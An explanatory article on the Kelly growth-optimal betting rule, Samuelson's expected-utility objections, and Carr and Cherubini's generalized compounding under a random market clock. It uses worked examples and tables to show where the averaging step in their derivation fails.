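# Carr and Cherubini's Generalized Compounding: Kelly's Growth Rule and Samuelson's Critique

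## Kelly's rule and Samuelson's objection

Generalized compounding is a theory of how invested wealth grows when the market runs at an uneven, random pace. Peter Carr and Umberto Cherubini set it out in 2022 in *Generalized Compounding and Growth Optimal Portfolios: Reconciling Kelly and Samuelson*. The subtitle refers to an old dispute over how much of one's wealth to risk. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, John L. Kelly Jr. (1956) showed that a gambler who reinvests his winnings will, given enough bets, overtake his rivals if he maximizes the average logarithm of his wealth at every bet. The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics but argued that a person with a different taste for risk has no reason to follow Kelly's rule. Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, took Kelly's side, and *The numeraire property and long-term growth optimality for drawdown-constrained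 investments* (2012) calls the debate one of the oldest in the literature on portfolio selection.

Carr and Cherubini argue that a random market clock changes the growth-maximizing rule and brings it close to the risk-averse preferences that Samuelson defended. Their argument assumes both the theorem about growth and the theory of preference from the older debate.

### Why the logarithm

The gross return R is the factor by which one round multiplies wealth, so that 1.05 means a gain of 5%. An investor who starts with W_0 and reinvests everything has, after N rounds,

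W_N = W_0 × R_1 × R_2 × … × R_N.

The law of large numbers concerns averages of sums, and this is a product. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

log(W_N/W_0) = log R_1 + log R_2 + … + log R_N.

Dividing by N makes the right-hand side an average of N random draws of log R. If the rounds are independent and identically distributed, this average converges with probability one to E[log R], the expected value of log R. The limit of (1/N) log(W_N/W_0) is the long-run growth rate, the growth per round that a single investor gets over a long enough history. To maximize this rate, an investor should follow the Kelly rule and stake the fraction of wealth that maximizes E[log R].

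Kelly reached his rule from information theory. His gambler hears the results of ball games over a noisy private wire while he can still bet at the original odds. At fair odds, the best growth rate he can achieve equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, as Claude Shannon defined it.

The usual worked example comes from Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*. Edward Thorp is the mathematician who took Kelly's rule first to the blackjack tables and then to a hedge fund. A coin pays even money and comes up in the player's favour with probability p = 0.53, against q = 0.47. Staking a fraction f of wealth gives the growth rate

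g(f) = p log(1+f) + q log(1−f).

The derivative, p/(1+f) − q/(1−f), is zero at f = p − q = 0.06. At that stake g is 0.001801, or about 0.18% a bet, and the bankroll takes about 385 bets to double. It grows more slowly at any smaller or larger stake. Beyond a stake of about 12%, the growth rate is negative and wealth sinks towards zero, although every bet still has a positive expected gain.

The ensemble average, which is the mean over many parallel copies of a gamble, differs here from the time average, which is taken over one long history. If players stake everything on each toss, their ensemble average wealth grows by a factor of 1.06 per bet, the most this coin allows, yet fewer than two in a thousand survive ten tosses. The mean rises because a shrinking share of players hold enormous fortunes. Ergodicity economics, a later research programme, starts from this difference between the two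 averages.

Kelly said explicitly that his rule did not depend on how the gambler values money. His reason was that "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets". He illustrated this with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. That man's gains add up instead of multiplying, so he should maximize plain expected value. Kelly also conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune against being broke, which is much of what Samuelson later argued.

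### Breiman's theorem

Kelly had compared his gambler only with others who also stake a fixed fraction. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Breiman let rivals change their stakes from round to round based on past results. He assumed independent repetitions of one game with finitely many outcomes. He proved that if S*_n is the log-maximizer's fortune after n rounds and S_n is a rival's, the ratio S_n/S*_n converges with probability one to a finite limit whose expected value is at most 1. If the rival's betting does not come close to the log-maximizer's in the long run, S*_n/S_n goes to infinity. Under a further technical condition, the log-maximizer also asymptotically minimizes the expected number of rounds needed to reach a distant target.

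Breiman worked with the ratio of fortunes because the growth rate alone can miss large differences between them. Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, point out that a fortune that stays at 1 and one that grows like exp(√n) have the same long-run growth rate, since √n/n goes to zero. They extended the result from finitely many outcomes to any returns with a finite expectation, and showed that after any number of rounds, the expected ratio of a rival's fortune to the log-maximizer's is at most 1. Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, dropped the assumption of independence and proved that maximizing the expected log return, given what the investor knows at each stage, is optimal in the long run for any distribution of market returns.

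In the basic case, where rounds are independent and identically distributed, the requirement is that the expected logarithm be finite. The distribution need not be lognormal, contrary to a recurring claim in the literature.

### Expected utility and the hundred bets

Samuelson started from preferences. In expected utility theory, a utility function u assigns a value to each level of wealth, and the agent picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of u. Power utility, u(x) = x^γ/γ, is a convenient family of these functions, in which a lower γ means more aversion to risk. At γ = 1 the agent cares only about average wealth, at γ = 1/2 the function is 2√x, and at γ = −1 it is −1/x. Subtracting the constant 1/γ doesn't change how the agent ranks options, and the resulting function approaches the logarithm as γ goes to 0.

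In this view, Kelly's bettor is one member of a large family. Finkelstein and Whitley say it is a misunderstanding to think Kelly's rule depends on logarithmic utility, since the growth theorem holds whatever the bettor's utility function. The dispute is over which recommendations the theorem justifies.

Samuelson's first paper on the matter, *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), describes a bet he offered colleagues at lunch, a coin toss in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague declined the single toss but said he would take a hundred of them. He was right about the odds, since he needed only 34 wins in 100 to come out ahead, and the chance of that is above 99%. Samuelson replied with a theorem that anyone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the sequence might bring him to must also refuse the sequence. The proof works backwards from the last toss. Having played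 99 tosses, he would decline the hundredth, so he should never contract for it, and the same reasoning removes the 99th and all the others. Samuelson thought the colleague wanted a hundred bets in which he would win $2 or lose $1, which would divide one risk into smaller ones instead of adding a hundred full-sized risks together.

These are fixed dollar bets with no reinvestment, and the theorem does not apply to a Kelly bettor. A person with log utility accepts the single toss whenever his wealth W exceeds $200, because (1 + 200/W)(1 − 100/W) is then greater than 1. The paper does undermine an inference that Kelly's admirers were prone to make, that a bet is worth taking because the bettor is almost sure to come out ahead.

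Samuelson pressed this further by showing that always choosing the option more likely to leave one better off can produce circular rankings. Suppose X is slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, Y changes nothing, and Z is slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. X beats Y and Y beats Z, yet Z beats X about three times in four. Growth rates are numbers, so ranking by them cannot be circular, and Kelly's ranking avoids the objection in the limit. Over short runs, the probability of being ahead does not favour Kelly. By Thorp's formula, in two tosses of the 0.53 coin, any stake below the Kelly stake of 6% finishes ahead of it 72% of the time.

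### The gamble of 1971

Samuelson attacked Kelly's rule directly in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011). He granted that maximizing the expected log makes it "virtually certain" that one ends a long sequence with more wealth, but denied that this makes the strategy optimal, or even nearly optimal, over any finite number of periods. He used power utility as a counterexample.

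The Fight Finance teaching sheet *Geometric and Arithmetic Averages* reproduces the figures for Samuelson's gambler-investor, who must put everything into one of three options. The first multiplies wealth by 2.70 or 0.30 with equal chance, the second by 1.44 or 0.81, and the third is cash. The first has a mean factor of 1.5, but its typical factor, the geometric mean √(2.70 × 0.30), is 0.9, so a person who keeps playing it almost surely loses nearly everything. An investor with square-root utility still chooses it, because the expected square root of the gross return is (√2.70 + √0.30)/2 = 1.095, which is above 1. Since the rounds are independent and the utility function is a power, expected utility after N rounds is 1.095^N times its starting value. The investor therefore prefers the first option to cash at every horizon, and the margin grows with the number of rounds.

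The following table converts this into certainty equivalents: the sure gross return per round that each investor would value as highly as the gamble.

| Utility function | 2.70 or 0.30 | 1.44 or 0.81 | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (average wealth) | 1.500 | 1.125 | 1 |
| γ = 1/2 (square root) | 1.200 | 1.103 | 1 |
| γ = 0 (logarithm) | 0.900 | 1.080 | 1 |
| γ = −2 | 0.422 | 0.998 | 1 |

The square-root investor takes the wild gamble, the log investor takes the milder one, and the investor with γ = −2 keeps his cash. Each makes the same choice whether there is one round or a thousand.

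The square-root investor has about an 18% chance of having more than he started with after 100 rounds, and about a 0.13% chance after 1,000. His expected utility comes mainly from histories in which he wins about three rounds in four, and the chance of 75 or more wins in 100 is roughly one in 3.5 million. *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* makes this point in general form in reply to Samuelson. It argues that his counterexamples depend on events whose probability vanishes with time, so an investor who follows his own utility function will almost surely end up with less utility than if he had followed Kelly. The reply is accurate, but it does not refute Samuelson, because an expected-utility maximizer by definition weighs rare outcomes by their size as well as their probability.

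The square-root example is also easy to dismiss because that investor takes more risk than a log investor, but Samuelson gave a more cautious example too. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, reports it from letters that Samuelson sent him. A stock turns each dollar into $4 or 25 cents with equal chance, and cash earns nothing. Tom, who has square-root utility, puts everything into the stock. Dick, the log investor, puts in half. Harriet, whose utility is −1/W, puts in two-ninths, which gives her a certainty equivalent of 1.111 per round. If she copies Dick's portfolio, it falls to exactly 1.000, the same as holding cash, so Kelly's rule removes the whole benefit she gets from having the stock available. Her loss relative to her own choice compounds over repeated rounds.

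### How long is the long run?

William Ziemba, who used Kelly betting at racetracks and in futures markets, called Samuelson's points theoretically correct. The first was that the rule maximizes expected utility only for log utility, and Ziemba denied that Kelly's proponents had ever claimed otherwise. Samuelson also insisted in his letters that no run is long enough to guarantee that the Kelly investor ends up with more money than someone who invests differently. Ziemba agreed. He simulated 700 successive bets, each with an expected gain of 14%, from a starting wealth of 1,000, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The median player finished with 17,269 and 166 players multiplied their money more than a hundredfold, but one finished with 18. Halving every stake raised the worst result to 145 and the number of players who finished ahead from 870 to 954, but only one player then multiplied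 their money more than a hundredfold.

Thorp's calculations support the same conclusion. For a coin with p = 0.51, the Kelly stake is 2%. After 10,000 tosses, its lead over a stake of 1% or 3% is only half a standard deviation, which gives it roughly a 69% chance of being ahead. A lead of two standard deviations takes 160,000 tosses. Thorp conceded that the wait "can vary without limit", but he did not accept that a slow advantage is negligible. If two games have edges of 1.0% and 1.1%, a player needs two million trials before the better game has an 84% chance of having paid more, yet the choice between them still matters. The analogy is reasonable, but it assumes that a higher growth rate is better, just as a higher edge plainly is, and Harriet would not accept that assumption.

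Both men recommended smaller stakes in practice. By Thorp's approximation, a full Kelly bettor's chance of ever falling to a fraction x of his starting bankroll is x, so he has an even chance of seeing his money halved at some point. Thorp reported that most cautious gamblers find this uncomfortable and bet less. A believer in expected utility would say that by betting less they reveal a γ below zero.

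### The lognormal shortcut

Merton and Samuelson (1974), in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*, rejected a compromise that seemed open to the growth school. The compromise was to judge any long-run strategy by the mean and variance of log wealth alone, trading one against the other according to taste. It relied on the central limit theorem. Log wealth is a sum, so its distribution should become closer to normal over time, and that of wealth closer to lognormal. In Ziemba's summary, criteria based on this approximation are inconsistent with expected utility, as is any criterion based on the limit of expected utility as time goes to infinity.

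For Samuelson's own gamble, a lognormal approximation that matches the mean and variance of the log return overstates average wealth after 100 rounds by a factor of about 10,000, and the square-root investor's expected utility by a factor of about two. Both errors grow with the number of rounds. These expectations depend on the tails of the distribution, where the central limit theorem is less accurate than in the middle.

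Ziemba answered by citing results from David Luenberger, who defined preferences directly over infinite sequences of wealth, which avoided the limit of expected utilities. For such preferences, it is legitimate to maximize the expected log or to trade it against the variance of the log. Ziemba added that the question has little relevance to most applications, which run for a long but finite time.

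### What remains in dispute

Both sides accept the theorem. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), Samuelson conceded that the log-maximizer will, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", but he kept to his own taste for risk. In some settings, the two sides would hold the same assets. Levy's *The maximum geometric mean criterion* found that for portfolios of stocks and bonds over long finite horizons, the growth-optimal choice coincides with the expected-utility choice for every risk-aversion parameter below 1.7. Log utility usually corresponds to a parameter of 1.

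The disagreement is about whether the theorem gives everyone a reason to maximize log wealth. According to *Kelly isn't just about logarithmic utility*, an essay on LessWrong, most arguments from repeated betting rest on the assumption that people care about typical outcomes, whereas a strict expected-utility maximizer cares about average ones. Markowitz, as Ziemba quotes him, said that whether the log rule is optimal depends on which utility function stays fixed as the game gets longer. If utility is a function of final wealth, the log rule does not become optimal however long the investor plays, and Samuelson is right. If it is a function of the growth rate the investor achieves, the log rule is optimal in the limit.

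## How a random clock changes the growth rule

Peter Carr, who taught financial engineering at New York University, had worked on random market clocks since the 1990s. He and Dilip Madan also showed how to hedge any sufficiently smooth payoff with a fixed portfolio of options, a result Gatheral (2022) describes in *Peter Carr and the variance contract*. Umberto Cherubini, an economist at the University of Bologna, presented his joint paper with Carr at a memorial conference for Carr in June 2022, and *The Journal of Derivatives* published it that winter.

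### Market time and calendar time

Prices move a lot on some trading days and hardly at all on others. Financial economists often model this by separating calendar time from market time, which runs fast when trading is busy and slowly when it is quiet. Peter Clark proposed such a model in 1973. In *Time Changes for Lévy Processes*, Geman, Madan and Yor (2001) cite evidence for this kind of model from the S&P 500 stock index, whose one-minute returns are far from normally distributed but whose returns per trade are normal.

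*Processes that can be Embedded in Brownian Motion* (Monroe, 1978) also supports the idea, by proving that running Brownian motion on a random clock produces exactly the local semimartingales. Brownian motion is a continuous random path whose change over any stretch of time is normally distributed, with a variance proportional to the length of the stretch. Semimartingales are a very broad class, and the logarithm of a price must belong to it if traders cannot make a riskless profit. Almost any reasonable model of a price therefore amounts to Brownian motion run on a random clock. The theorem puts few limits on the clock, however. Geman and colleagues point out that the clock may depend on the price, and that the amounts of market time that pass in successive periods may depend on one another.

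Madan, Carr and Chang (1998), in *The Variance Gamma Process and Option Pricing*, used a clock that advances by independent random amounts drawn from a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers. Their variance gamma model includes the Black–Scholes model, the standard theory of option prices, as the special case in which the clock runs steadily. They rejected that special case using data on the S&P 500 and its options. Actual returns had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the returns implied by option prices had even heavier tails and were skewed towards losses.

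### From the clock to a growth rule

The random clock Z is the amount of market time that passes in one unit of calendar time. It is positive and has mean 1, and its variance θ measures how unevenly the market runs. Carr and Cherubini write the gross return in round i as

R_i = exp(s_i Z_i),

where s_i is the growth rate per unit of market time. With s = 0.05, a day of average length multiplies wealth by exp(0.05) = 1.051, and a day on which twice as much market time passes multiplies it by exp(0.10) = 1.105. In the fuller account that Cherubini (2025), in *Betting Around the Clock Time Change and Long Term Model Risk*, gives of the derivation, the s_i are independent draws from a normal distribution and the Z_i are independent draws of the clock.

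The next step averages each return over the clock while holding s_i fixed. The result is the clock-averaged return

R̃_i = E[exp(s_i Z)] = ψ(s_i),

where ψ is the moment generating function of Z. If the clock is steady, so that Z always equals 1, ψ is the exponential function and its inverse ψ^-1 is the logarithm.

After N rounds, wealth has grown by the factor

W_N/W_0 = exp(s_1 Z_1 + s_2 Z_2 + … + s_N Z_N).

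Carr and Cherubini replace every s_i in this sum by the mean s̄ of all of them, which leaves exp(s̄(Z_1 + … + Z_N)). Since the clock readings are independent and have the same distribution, the expected value of this expression is a product of N identical terms:

E[exp(s̄(Z_1 + … + Z_N))] = ψ(s̄)^N.

The N-th root is ψ(s̄). Each s_i equals ψ^-1(R̃_i), so the average growth factor per round becomes

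ψ( [ψ^-1(R̃_1) + … + ψ^-1(R̃_N)] / N ).

This is a Kolmogorov mean, which transforms each number with a function, takes the ordinary average and reverses the transformation. The geometric mean is the Kolmogorov mean that uses the logarithm. Andrey Kolmogorov proved that every average with a few natural properties has this form. One such property is that replacing some of the numbers by their own average leaves the overall average unchanged.

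By the law of large numbers, the average inside the brackets converges to the expected value of ψ^-1(R̃). Here ψ^-1 turns the growth of wealth into a sum, as the logarithm does in Kelly's derivation. Cherubini then replaces the clock-averaged return R̃ with the return R. The resulting generalized growth rule is to maximize the expected value of ψ^-1(R) instead of log R. For a coin that lands in the bettor's favour with probability p and against the bettor with probability q, the rule is to choose the stake f that maximizes p ψ^-1(1+f) + q ψ^-1(1−f).

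### Gamma and inverse Gaussian clocks

For a gamma clock with mean 1 and variance θ,

ψ(s) = (1 − θs)^(−1/θ),

provided that s is below 1/θ. Above that limit the clock average is infinite. Setting γ = −θ and solving for s gives

ψ^-1(R) = (R^γ − 1)/γ.

Apart from a constant, this is power utility, R^γ/γ, the family Samuelson used to argue against Kelly's rule. A clock variance of 0.5 corresponds to γ = −0.5, which makes the rule more cautious than log utility.

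The inverse Gaussian distribution is another skewed distribution over positive numbers. A clock of this kind has

ψ(s) = exp( (1/θ)(1 − √(1 − 2θs)) ) and ψ^-1(R) = log R − (θ/2)(log R)².

The expected value of ψ^-1(R) is now the mean log return minus a penalty on the average squared log return. Carr and Cherubini compare this to the mean-variance approach to choosing portfolios. The average squared log return is the variance plus the square of the mean, so the comparison is close when the mean log return per round is small.

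The following table compares the three functions for a clock variance of 0.5.

| Gross return R | log R | ψ^-1(R), gamma clock | ψ^-1(R), inverse Gaussian clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.693 | −0.828 | −0.813 |
| 0.94 | −0.0619 | −0.0628 | −0.0628 |
| 1.06 | 0.0583 | 0.0574 | 0.0574 |
| 2.00 | 0.693 | 0.586 | 0.573 |

Both clocks reduce the value of a gain and increase the weight of a loss. For small returns they give almost the same numbers, because the gamma function also equals log R − (θ/2)(log R)², apart from terms of third order and higher. They differ for very large returns. With θ = 0.5, the inverse Gaussian function peaks at R = e², about 7.4, and falls for higher returns. As θ goes to zero, both functions approach log R, which gives Kelly's rule.

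Physicists already knew the gamma formula from Tsallis algebra. This algebra replaces the exponential and the logarithm with the power functions ψ and ψ^-1 above, and it redefines multiplication so that ψ^-1 turns products into sums, as the logarithm does for ordinary multiplication.

The slides from the memorial conference quote Samuelson's complaint that Kelly's rule amounts to "gratuitously ruling out arbitrary γ" in favour of the logarithm. Carr and Cherubini answer that the market determines γ. They say they applied Kelly's approach in Tsallis algebra and found Samuelson's formula, and add, "Unlike Samuelson, we do not use expected utility." Their γ is minus the variance of the clock, which is the same for everyone who invests in that market, whereas Samuelson's varies from person to person.

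### Testing the averaging step

This claim depends on the step that replaces s_1 Z_1 + … + s_N Z_N by s̄(Z_1 + … + Z_N). With independent clocks, the replacement is exact only when all the s_i are equal. Take two rounds with s = 0.5 and s = −0.5, and a gamma clock with θ = 0.5, so that ψ(s) = (1 − s/2)^(−2). The clock-averaged returns are

ψ(0.5) = 0.75^(−2) = 1.778 and ψ(−0.5) = 1.25^(−2) = 0.640.

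The two clock readings are independent, so the average wealth factor over both rounds is the product of these numbers, 1.138. Carr and Cherubini's formula uses s̄ = 0 and gives ψ(0)² = 1. With an inverse Gaussian clock of the same variance, the true average wealth factor is 1.146, and the formula again gives 1.

Any error in the formula understates average wealth, because the logarithm of a moment generating function is convex, so the average of log ψ(s_i) is at least log ψ(s̄). The error does not shrink over time. If 50 rounds have s = 0.5 and 50 have s = −0.5, the true average wealth factor is about 635, while the formula still gives 1.

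Cherubini justifies the step with an assumption about covariance. The exponent splits exactly into two parts:

s_1 Z_1 + … + s_N Z_N = s̄(Z_1 + … + Z_N) + N × cov(s, Z),

where cov(s, Z) is the sample covariance between the growth rates and the clock readings. He sets the covariance to zero. If s and Z are independent, the sample covariance does approach zero as N grows, but the exponent contains N times the covariance, and the typical size of that term grows like √N. Its positive and negative values do not cancel inside an expectation, because the exponential function magnifies the positive ones. An extra 0.5 in the exponent multiplies wealth by 1.65 and a missing 0.5 multiplies it by 0.61, and the average of the two factors is 1.13. In the two-round example, the covariance is zero only if the clock runs at exactly the same speed in both rounds.

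The next line of the proof treats the clock readings as independent to obtain ψ(s̄)^N, so the replacement cannot be justified by assuming that a single reading applies to all the rounds. That assumption would make the covariance zero whatever the s_i are, but the average would then be ψ(N s̄).

Without the replacement, the average wealth factor for given s_i is the ordinary product ψ(s_1) × … × ψ(s_N). Its N-th root is the geometric mean of the clock-averaged returns, and the logarithm is the function that turns this product into a sum. Exact averaging over independent clocks therefore gives ordinary compounding.

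### Actual and clock-averaged returns

An investor lives through one sequence of clock readings and does not receive the average over all of them. In Carr and Cherubini's own model, the investor's growth per round is

(1/N) log(W_N/W_0) = (s_1 Z_1 + … + s_N Z_N)/N.

When s and Z are independent, this converges with probability one to E[s] × E[Z], which equals E[s] because the clock has mean 1. This limit is also the expected logarithm of the actual return, so Kelly's rule still maximizes long-run growth. With independent readings, the law of large numbers applies to the clock as well, so the uncertainty it adds does not persist over an infinite horizon, although Cherubini suggests that it does. If θ = 0.5, the average clock reading over 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of 0.007.

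The function ψ^-1 also gives the right growth rate, but only when applied to clock-averaged returns. By definition, ψ^-1(R̃) = s, so its expected value is E[s]. The table below continues the example, with s = 0.5 or −0.5 equally likely in each round and a gamma clock with θ = 0.5. The investor's true long-run growth rate is zero.

| | Actual return R | Clock-averaged return R̃ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected logarithm | 0 | 0.065 |
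| Expected value of ψ^-1 | −0.096 | 0 |

The logarithm of the actual return and ψ^-1 of the clock-averaged return both give the correct answer. Applying ψ^-1 to actual returns is an error because it counts the clock twice. In the coin-tossing rule above, 1+f and 1−f are the amounts the bettor actually receives per unit of wealth, so ψ^-1 is the wrong function for them. It would be the right function if 1+f and 1−f were only average payouts and the clock determined the actual ones. Kelly's rule, applied to those actual payouts, would recommend the same stake as the rule that uses ψ^-1.

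### How the standard model uses the clock

Carr and Cherubini present the gamma case as the variance gamma model, but their return, exp(sZ) with a normal s, does not have the distribution that Carr helped define in 1998. In that earlier model, by Madan and colleagues, the log return for a given clock reading Z is normal, with mean and variance both proportional to Z. The random part of the return therefore grows with √Z, as in Brownian motion, where ups and downs partly cancel over a longer stretch of market time. If four times as much market time passes as usual, the random part doubles in the 1998 model but quadruples in exp(sZ), because there the same s applies to the whole period.

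The difference shows up in the kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that equals 3 for a normal distribution. For a variance gamma return with no drift, the kurtosis is 3(1 + θ), or 4.5 when θ = 0.5. For sZ, with s normal around zero and the same gamma clock, it is 3(1 + 2θ)(1 + 3θ)/(1 + θ), or 10. A value of θ estimated from the standard model therefore has a much stronger effect when used in exp(sZ). The derivation also does not carry over to the standard model, because averaging a return with a √Z term over the clock does not give ψ(s).

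### The claim about lognormal returns

According to Cherubini, he and Carr proved that Kelly's rule is "only optimal if gross returns are log-normal". The argument starts from Monroe's theorem, which represents every price process as Brownian motion on some clock. If only a steady clock makes ψ^-1 the logarithm, then only a steady clock supports Kelly's rule, and Brownian motion on a steady clock has lognormal returns.

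Breiman's theorem contradicts this conclusion. It covers games with finitely many outcomes, such as Kelly's coin toss, and no such game has lognormal returns. The conclusion comes from the averaging step and from substituting R for R̃. It does not come from Monroe's theorem, which describes how one can represent a price process and implies nothing about which function of wealth an investor should average.

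In *Kelly Criterion*, Lototsky and Pollok (2023) give an extreme example of a return that is not lognormal. They square a draw from the Cauchy distribution, which has such heavy tails that the expected return on the bet is infinite, but the expected logarithm is finite. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of his wealth has a long-run growth rate of 2 log(√f + √(1−f)). This rate reaches its maximum of log 2 at f = 1/2, equivalent to doubling his wealth every round.

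Carr and Cherubini also study a random clock by letting the number of bets that an investor makes before a given date be random. The bets come in very quick succession, and each has a small mean return and a small variance, proportional to μ and σ². In the limit, if the investor stakes a fraction f of wealth on each bet, log wealth grows by fμ − f²σ²/2 multiplied by the market time that has passed. They chose a clock whose readings have no finite mean, so the growth rate remains random however long the investor waits. But the clock multiplies the growth rate of every stake by the same positive number, so the best stake is always f = μ/σ².

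A random clock can still change the best stake if it makes prices jump, because the investor cannot adjust his holdings during the jump. Lototsky and Pollok derive a separate formula for returns with jumps, and the stake it gives can differ from μ/σ². They find this stake, as Kelly did, by maximizing the long-run growth rate of the logarithm of wealth.

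## What the calculations show about bet size

In *Betting Around the Clock*, Cherubini applies the generalized growth rule to two bets from Rotando and Thorp's 1992 paper *The Kelly Criterion and the Stock Market*, a biased coin and a uniformly distributed stock return. Rotando and Thorp had studied what happens to a gambler who departs from Kelly's rule, while Cherubini considers one who follows it when the market runs on a random clock. He concludes that this gambler bets too much and that the gambler's wealth grows more slowly than the rule predicts.

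### The coin with a random clock

Cherubini uses the coin from Thorp's example, with p = 0.53, and a gamma clock with a variance of θ = 0.5. He calculates the best stake and the ruin threshold, which is the stake at which the growth rate falls to zero. Ruin, as Thorp defines it, means that with probability one, wealth eventually falls below any positive floor and stays there. The generalized rule lowers the best stake from 6% of wealth to 4% and the ruin threshold from about 12% to 8%.

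A short approximation explains these numbers. For small returns, both clocks of the previous section give a ψ^-1(R) close to log R − (θ/2)(log R)². If x is a small gain or loss, log(1+x) is about x − x²/2 and its square is about x², so

ψ^-1(1+x) ≈ x − (1+θ)x²/2.

The coin gives x = f with probability p and x = −f with probability q, which makes the growth rate

G(f) ≈ (p−q)f − (1+θ)f²/2.

This is a parabola that peaks at f = (p−q)/(1+θ) and returns to zero at twice that stake. The generalized rule therefore divides both Kelly's stake and his ruin threshold by roughly 1+θ. Cherubini notes as a curiosity that a clock variance of 1 would put the ruin threshold exactly at Kelly's stake of 6%. In the approximation, the threshold is twice Kelly's stake divided by 1+θ, so the two are equal when θ = 1. For a gamma clock with this variance, they are exactly equal whatever the bias of the coin.

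### When Kelly's rule overbets

Whether a 4% bet is better than a 6% bet depends on whether 1+f and 1−f are actual or clock-averaged returns. The table gives the true long-run growth per bet in each case, with θ = 0.5.

| Stake | 1+f and 1−f are actual returns | 1+f and 1−f are clock-averaged returns |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.160% | 0.120% |
| 6% | 0.180% | 0.090% |
| 10% | 0.099% | −0.152% |

If the returns are actual, Kelly's 6% stake is best, and a bettor who cuts it to 4% gives up about a ninth of his growth.

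The 10% stake is a sharper test, because it lies above Cherubini's ruin threshold and below Kelly's. Wealth is the product of the returns, so the average of their logarithms determines whether it grows or shrinks in the long run. At this stake that average is positive, so by Thorp's theorem the bettor's wealth eventually rises above any limit. Cherubini argues that Thorp's proof about ruin carries over unchanged, since it needs only some transformation of returns to which the law of large numbers applies. The average of ψ^-1(R) converges to a negative number here, but that doesn't imply that the product of the returns shrinks.

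If the returns are clock-averaged, 4% is the better stake, and a bettor who stakes 6% loses a quarter of the available growth. But Kelly's rule also recommends 4% when applied to the actual returns, which vary with the clock. A win at a 4% stake multiplies wealth by 1.040 when the clock runs at its average speed and by 1.081 when it runs twice as fast. A bettor overbets by putting average payouts into Kelly's formula as if they were certain.

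*Kelly Criterion for Variable Pay-off* (Pérez Marco, 2014) proves a similar result without a clock. When the payoff of a game is random, the Kelly stake is smaller than in the same game with a constant payoff equal to the average. Suppose a win with the 0.53 coin pays half the stake or one and a half times the stake with equal chance. The average payout is still even money, but the best stake falls from 6% to 5.4%. A bettor who applies Kelly's rule to the full distribution of payoffs gets this reduction without a separate adjustment.

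The clock-averaged reading also fits a coin toss badly, because it lets a bettor lose more than the stake. If the stake is 4% of wealth and the clock runs twice as fast as usual, a losing toss takes 7.9% of wealth. With this gamma clock, about 41% of losing tosses would take more than the stake. An investor who trades on borrowed money can lose more than he put in, but Kelly's gambler can't. The returns on the coin must therefore be read as actual returns, and the right stake is still Kelly's 6%.

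A bettor may still prefer 4% because it is safer, with a standard deviation of the log return a third lower than at 6%. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, propose maximizing the expected log return minus a penalty proportional to its variance, weighted by the investor's aversion to risk. If that weight is θ/2, or 0.25 here, their rule also gives a stake of 4.0%. The two rules agree because the generalized rule subtracts θ/2 times the average squared log return, which for small bets is almost the same as the variance. Applied to actual returns, the generalized rule is a cautious version of Kelly's in which the clock variance, rather than the investor's aversion to risk, sets the weight on the penalty.

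### Estimates from share indices

Cherubini's second example uses clock variances from published fits of the variance gamma model to share indices. Hurst, Platen and Rachev (1997) estimated them for the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and Madan and colleagues (1998) and Seneta (2004) for the S&P 500. Cherubini applies each estimate to the same uniformly distributed return. The last column below shows the growth rate, under the generalized rule, of an investor who keeps to Kelly's stake of 63.5%.

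| Index and sample | θ | Best stake | Ruin threshold | Growth at best stake | Growth at 63.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 1973–93 | 0.636 | 39.3% | 76.8% | 2.87% | 1.73% |
| Dow Jones, without the 1987 crash | 0.584 | 40.6% | 78.9% | 2.97% | 1.98% |
| S&P 500, 1992–94 | 0.730 | 37.2% | 72.7% | 2.72% | 1.29% |
| S&P 500, 1977–81, first estimate | 0.422 | 45.2% | 86.9% | 3.31% | 2.74% |
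| S&P 500, 1977–81, second estimate | 0.382 | 46.5% | 89.4% | 3.41% | 2.93% |
| Steady clock | 0 | 63.5% | 117.1% | 4.71% | 4.71% |

With a steady clock, the investor could borrow up to 17% of his wealth to buy more stock before reaching the ruin threshold, but with any of the estimated clocks, investing all his wealth would ruin him even without borrowing. Kelly's 63.5% stays below the threshold in every row, but attainable growth drops from 4.71% to between 2.7% and 3.4%. Cherubini's text gives the best stakes as 40% to 46%, although his table shows values as low as 37%. Dividing 63.5% by 1+θ comes within about one percentage point of each best stake, so the approximation for the coin also works for this much larger bet.

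The table combines clock variances from real indices with a hypothetical investment far riskier than the S&P 500, so its growth rates are not forecasts for an index fund. A return spread evenly between −70% and +100%, with a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 49%, reproduces the table's best stakes and growth rates. The S&P 500 had a mean return of 5.8% and a standard deviation of 21.6% over 59 years, according to historical figures that Rotando and Thorp used and Khanna (2016) repeats in a paper also called *The Kelly Criterion and the Stock Market*.

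As with the coin, the conclusion depends on the kind of return. If the returns between −70% and +100% are actual returns, an investor who cuts his stake to 37.2% grows at 3.9% per round, and one who cuts it to 46.5% grows at 4.4%. Both would grow faster, at 4.7%, if they staked Kelly's 63.5%. This case applies to an investor who works from the historical record of an index, because the record consists of actual returns, which already include the effect of the random clock.

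The time unit of the estimates, which the table does not give, also matters. Suppose the clock's daily readings are independent, with mean 1 and variance θ. Over T days, the market time elapsed has mean T and variance θT. Rescaling it to a mean of 1, as the theory requires, gives a variance of θ/T, so a clock that runs very unevenly from day to day is almost steady over yearly periods.

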